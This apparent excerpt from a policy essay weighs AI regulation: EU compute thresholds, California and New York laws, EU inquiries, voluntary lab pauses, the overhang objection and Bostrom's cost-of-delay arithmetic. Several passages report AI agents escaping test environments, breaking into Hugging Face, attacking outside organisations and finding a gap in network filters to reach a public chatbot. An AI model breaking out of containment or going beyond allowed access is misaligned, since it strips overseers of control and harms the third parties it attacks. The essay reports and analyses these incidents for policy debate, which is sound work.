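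In July 2025, France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that more than eight months later the Commission had not committed to changing the number. The Commission can do so without new legislation, so the legislative process cannot explain the delay.

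A higher threshold would miss a larger number of capable models, and the EU's current one already misses some. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, falls below it although it nearly matched Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be matched with 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, but that requires the kind of judgement the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

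Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The paper describes thresholds as necessary but not sufficient.

Governments also have few ways to check the figures they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for verifying that developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every run. Sastry and colleagues argued for governing AI through compute partly because officials could count chips and operations, but so far the law mostly leaves that counting to developers.

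### What governments have chosen to do

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger rule, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

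That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds but a weak reason for a veto, because the veto left small and large models alike as unregulated as before. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but requires neither audits nor a shutdown capability. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

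Opponents in Washington have tried to block state AI laws through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. There is a good case for one national rule instead of fifty, since every state's law affects the same few companies. But the House's moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a federal safety law.

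The most drastic American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason*, which opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it.

Industry opposition does not fully explain the lack of stronger law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the AI industry must slow down, and asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier.

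American officials have begun using older consumer protection law to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can punish a company for misleading its customers about safety, but it has no obvious power over a company that is open about taking a terrible risk.

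Congress could also subpoena the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz endorsed. The material might show how close Anthropic is to automating its research. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's own policy. Crossing that threshold does not oblige any government to act.

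### The European inquiry

The first serious test of the EU's powers came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, based on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

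The office asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. The question was sensible, and the staff who wrote it plainly understood what had gone wrong. But on 6 December, five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies and the office had not opened a formal case. Formal investigations might open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

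The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies there. An EU document on IPEX, an exchange for parliamentary papers, had already noted a need for guidance on the exemption. The singularitarians would have considered the exemption the most important part of the law, since an AI in a hard takeoff would do its damage before anyone put it on the market. China's exemption for unreleased models leaves a similar gap.

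### Yudkowsky's challenge today

In 2003, Yudkowsky issued a challenge to name a rule that was specific, enforceable and likely to improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Several current rules may qualify.

The EU imposes fairly specific duties on developers of the most advanced models. The Act sets out which models are presumed risky, and a voluntary code of practice details what their developers should do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has not. On paper, the duties are enforceable wherever a company has its headquarters, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, that would be roughly $0.9 billion to $1.35 billion based on its annualized revenue in the spring of 2026, or eight to twelve days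 of its recent spending on compute. Losing access to the European market would hurt the company much more.

Whether the duties make a safe outcome more likely depends on the research exemption. If the AI Office can make developers contain their tests properly, the duties would reduce a danger that has already appeared twice. If they apply only once a model goes on sale, they will do little about an AI that is dangerous before then.

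California's SB 53 is stronger on this point, because it requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a developer largely writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for violating that framework but not for writing a weak one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spends on compute in less than 15 minutes.

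Other developers and governments can learn from reports of incidents like the breaches of 2026, which killed nobody. SB 53 therefore probably meets his third condition, though only modestly, if progress is gradual, and fails it if the first dangerous AI comes without warning.

The proposed American ban would aim much more directly at the danger. Its weakness is the first condition, because recognising a "precursor" to superintelligence is far harder for an inspector than counting chips. The ban would also be national, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone.

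None of these rules makes much use of the advantage that concentrated computing gives governments. They set thresholds by compute but don't provide for inspectors to check the chips. The United States is best placed to do this because it has most of the largest data centres, but it required reports on large training runs for less than fifteen months. The EU has kept its rules, but it cannot inspect data centres in the United States without American cooperation. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Concentration has made the developers easier to find, but it has also led their government to see them as national assets to protect.

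## Whether regulation would do more harm than good

Today's AI laws are too weak to have done much harm or good, so nobody has really tested the early prediction that regulation would make AI more dangerous. But its supporters explained how the harm would come about, and later events give some evidence on most of those mechanisms.

### Careful and careless developers

Yudkowsky expected restrictions to slow careful projects and let careless ones take the lead. So far the leaders include the companies that talk most about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the top two models, both signed the EU's code of practice. Meta refused, and refusing has not put it in the lead. This is only weak evidence that the rules are harmless, because the EU could not enforce the companies' duties until August 2026, and companies may have signed because they expected the duties to be easy to meet.

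Companies have published little about the burden of complying with AI rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with the EU's AI Act, refers to situations in which the company's own practices "go beyond current legal requirements", so the law is not what slows it down there. The burdens OpenAI has disclosed come from safety work it chose to do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models, and that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. If a law required these measures, a developer that escaped it would have an advantage. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that other rules could reduce risk without slowing innovation much, and that governments should build up expertise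 before they regulate heavily.

The old argument also assumed that the leading researchers would be careful enough without a law. But *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, slowing the leaders could make AI safer even though they are more careful than their rivals.

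A national law does not bind foreign rivals. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury responded to calls for a slowdown by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But a US pause would also slow China, because its developers learn so much from American models. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the American lead was four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

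The economist Li Gan built a model around these estimates for *Agreements Have a Clock*. In it, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. The model also shows how a domestic law could backfire. Two of the rules Gan tested, a monthly cap on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research, lowered the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. Both rules slow the leader mostly in the late stages, so the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable, and two countries are then running the risk. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to slow Chinese developers too, through an agreement or by protecting American models from theft.

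### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026. After its agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

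The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length as 11 days, counted from the incident, so the wider pause may have been shorter. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running, as the Beijing business daily 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

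The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its main training runs at short notice and stay near the front. But they lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, was not working at full speed either. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after its own models had escaped from tests.

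Voluntary pauses like OpenAI's are a poor guide to how a legal pause would work. OpenAI chose what to stop, decided when it was safe to resume, and kept earning money from its customers. A government would have to define the forbidden work precisely enough to bind companies that wanted to continue, and check that they obeyed for months or years. However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that no lab can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. A law that stopped them all would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered.

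### Whether law would fix a wrong theory in place

OpenAI admitted that its argument that the September run was safe had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company discovered its mistake and changed its controls within days. Yudkowsky feared that a legislature would write this kind of mistake into law, as with the "Asimov laws" he expected, and then be unable to correct it.

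Current laws mostly avoid this by requiring reports, tests and security measures. For example, the EU's duty to report serious incidents makes sense whichever theory of AI safety is right, and the reports may help people find out which one is.

These rules are more likely to be too vague or too weak. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the reporting duty depends on a single disputed definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a proposed American framework, and noted that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law passed in 2022. The framework's main requirement is a government test before release, but the testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The likely result is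 what Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls "safety theater", in which paperwork crowds out work that would reduce the danger.

Stricter proposals carry more of the risk that Yudkowsky described. The AI Futures Project suggested allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tested this rule under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Depending on the assumptions, the rule lowered the chance of catastrophe by as much as 36 percentage points or raised it by as much as 12. Another proposal, which reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, lowered the chance of catastrophe under all ten sets. But in a separate calculation where safety research achieved nothing, that proposal raised it by about five points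 because the world spent longer with dangerous models.

A law can be based on a wrong theory about when safety research is most useful. Lawmakers can limit the damage by letting officials adjust the law's numbers as evidence comes in.

### The overhang

Another objection is that a pause would make AI arrive more suddenly later. Computing power would pile up while developers waited, and when the pause ended they could immediately train far larger models. Society would have had no intermediate models to get used to, and safety researchers would have had none to study. People call this build-up an overhang, though the term originally meant something slightly different. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AIs already exist when somebody finishes the software. Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in 2001, when he objected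 to laws that restrict research but leave the chip industry alone.

The size of the jump depends on what happens to chips and data centres during the pause. If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, the same budget would pay for a training run 3.3 times as large after three years. If companies also kept building data centres, so that the largest possible run kept growing fivefold a year, that run would be 125 times as large after three years.

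AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the overhang argument also requires the limit to end suddenly or developers to find a way round it, and developers to be able to use the extra computing power straight away. They might not be able to, because a very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done one a tenth of the size. A government could also raise the limit gradually instead of abolishing it at once. The overhang objection does not apply to policies that only make computing more expensive.

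The history of other technologies gives little support to the argument that pausing AI would create an overhang, with unusually fast progress once the pause ended. Jeffrey Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technical progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose very fast for two years. The Second World War had interrupted record attempts while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and drivers later put those engines into cars. But hardly anyone was spending money on the record, so it is a poor guide to a huge industry like AI. Heninger also pointed out that the cost trend of the 1960s implies that deregulation would make nuclear reactors a million times cheaper, which supporters of nuclear power do not expect.

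Heninger thought that a ban would drive away investors and students and reduce the demand for chips. The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes much the same case. A reader replied in the comments that three more generations of chips might let the same money buy 64 times as much computing. That figure assumes that each generation is four times as good as the last at no extra cost, a much faster improvement than the price trend supports.

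However, the claim about demand has become weaker. OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve customers in 2025, and those customers would remain during a pause in training. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause would require companies to use all their computing power for customers, which would give them a good reason to keep buying chips. An overhang is therefore more likely now than when Heninger wrote in 2023.

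Gan modelled an 18-month progression from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if this happens at full speed, using a figure from the AI Futures Project. In his model, part of the risk comes from each month that people spend with AI of a given ability, and part from each increase in ability.

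In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, during which the developer learns nothing about safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, where *H* is the cumulative hazard. Waiting adds 0.028 to *H*, because the first AI system is not very dangerous. Afterwards the developer has much more computing power and passes quickly through the later, more dangerous levels, which subtracts 0.201. A pause that starts after month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because people spend the wait with a more dangerous system.

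In this model the overhang reduces the risk, contrary to the objection. But Gan assumed that a step up in ability is equally dangerous however fast it happens. People who worry about an overhang think faster steps are more dangerous, and the model cannot be used to test that.

As an agreement goes on, growing computing power also leaves inspectors less time to catch a cheater. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The pause in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would last five years.

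Both problems would be smaller if governments limited chips as well as training. MIRI's draft does this only partly, since it would restrict work on better chips but leave existing ones in place. The AI Futures Project also proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", because idle chips could allow a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

### Nanotechnology did not win the race

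Yudkowsky wanted AI quickly because he expected that nanotechnology would otherwise wipe out humanity, perhaps by 2010. By December 2026 nobody had built a machine that could assemble arbitrary objects atom by atom, let alone one that could copy itself in the wild. The nanotechnology on the market consists of things like tiny features on chips, coatings, and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Powerful AI came before nanotechnological weapons, and would have done so even if a law had delayed it by ten years.

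Another weakness of the argument, visible at the time, was that delaying AI would also delay nanotechnology if AI was its most likely inventor. In Yudkowsky's own 2008 example, an AI invents nanotechnology within days.

Bostrom argues more generally that a pause would prolong exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could help remove. This is possible, but anyone who uses it to oppose a law has to explain which danger they mean, how likely it is, and why AI would reduce it on balance. For example, advanced AI helps defenders find security flaws, but it also helps criminals exploit them.

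### Governments and the race

Some early writers wanted governments to pay less attention to AI. Yudkowsky hoped to keep it out of politics, and Muehlhauser worried in 2012 that treating superintelligence as a weapon might start an arms race.

Private companies started a race to develop AI anyway. OpenAI began in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. When ChatGPT set off a rush of investment at the end of 2022, neither the United States nor the EU had a law in force regulating the development of such models.

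Many people in the AI race now want governments to help slow it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking for the tools to do so if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". OpenAI may hope for rules that suit it, but it is hard to argue that regulators would start a race when competitors are asking them to restrain one.

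Governments can still make the race worse. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. Trump wants to win and has resisted safety rules, so his case does not suggest that such rules make governments race. AI's commercial and military value would have attracted their attention anyway.

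One version of the worry that regulation would do harm applies to particular laws. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where it would be more secret and perhaps more destructive. A ban without exemptions, such as the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, avoids this in principle but is harder to get governments to accept.

### The benefits that delay would cost

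More wrote in 2000 that relinquishment would give up the chance to end ageing and death. Bostrom has since turned this argument into a calculation. Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that average to 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

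This argument compares launching AI now with never launching it, but most regulation would only delay it. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. So for people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if the extra safety work cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The AI Futures Project guessed that pacing American AI, with about a year to spare before China caught up, could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to around 40 per cent. If a takeover would kill everyone, the delay would be worth it even if the true reduction were only a fortieth of that guess.

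In most of Bostrom's models the best delay is short, often months or a few years, and he thinks it would be most useful once AGI exists and researchers can study it. His argument is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, because twenty years of deaths at the present rate would amount to about 15 per cent of the world's population. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that safety research is slow. On those assumptions a very long wait can be optimal even under Bostrom's own model, so much of their disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how fast research can make it safer.

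The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered. If future generations count too, extinction would be a far greater loss than a delay, and he had shown in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

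A slowdown could preserve some of AI's benefits. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, companies should move staff and computing power from it to safer research or to spreading the use of existing AI. MIRI's proposed halt would also allow specialised medical AI. The harm from delay therefore depends on how many of the hoped-for cures need a superintelligence.
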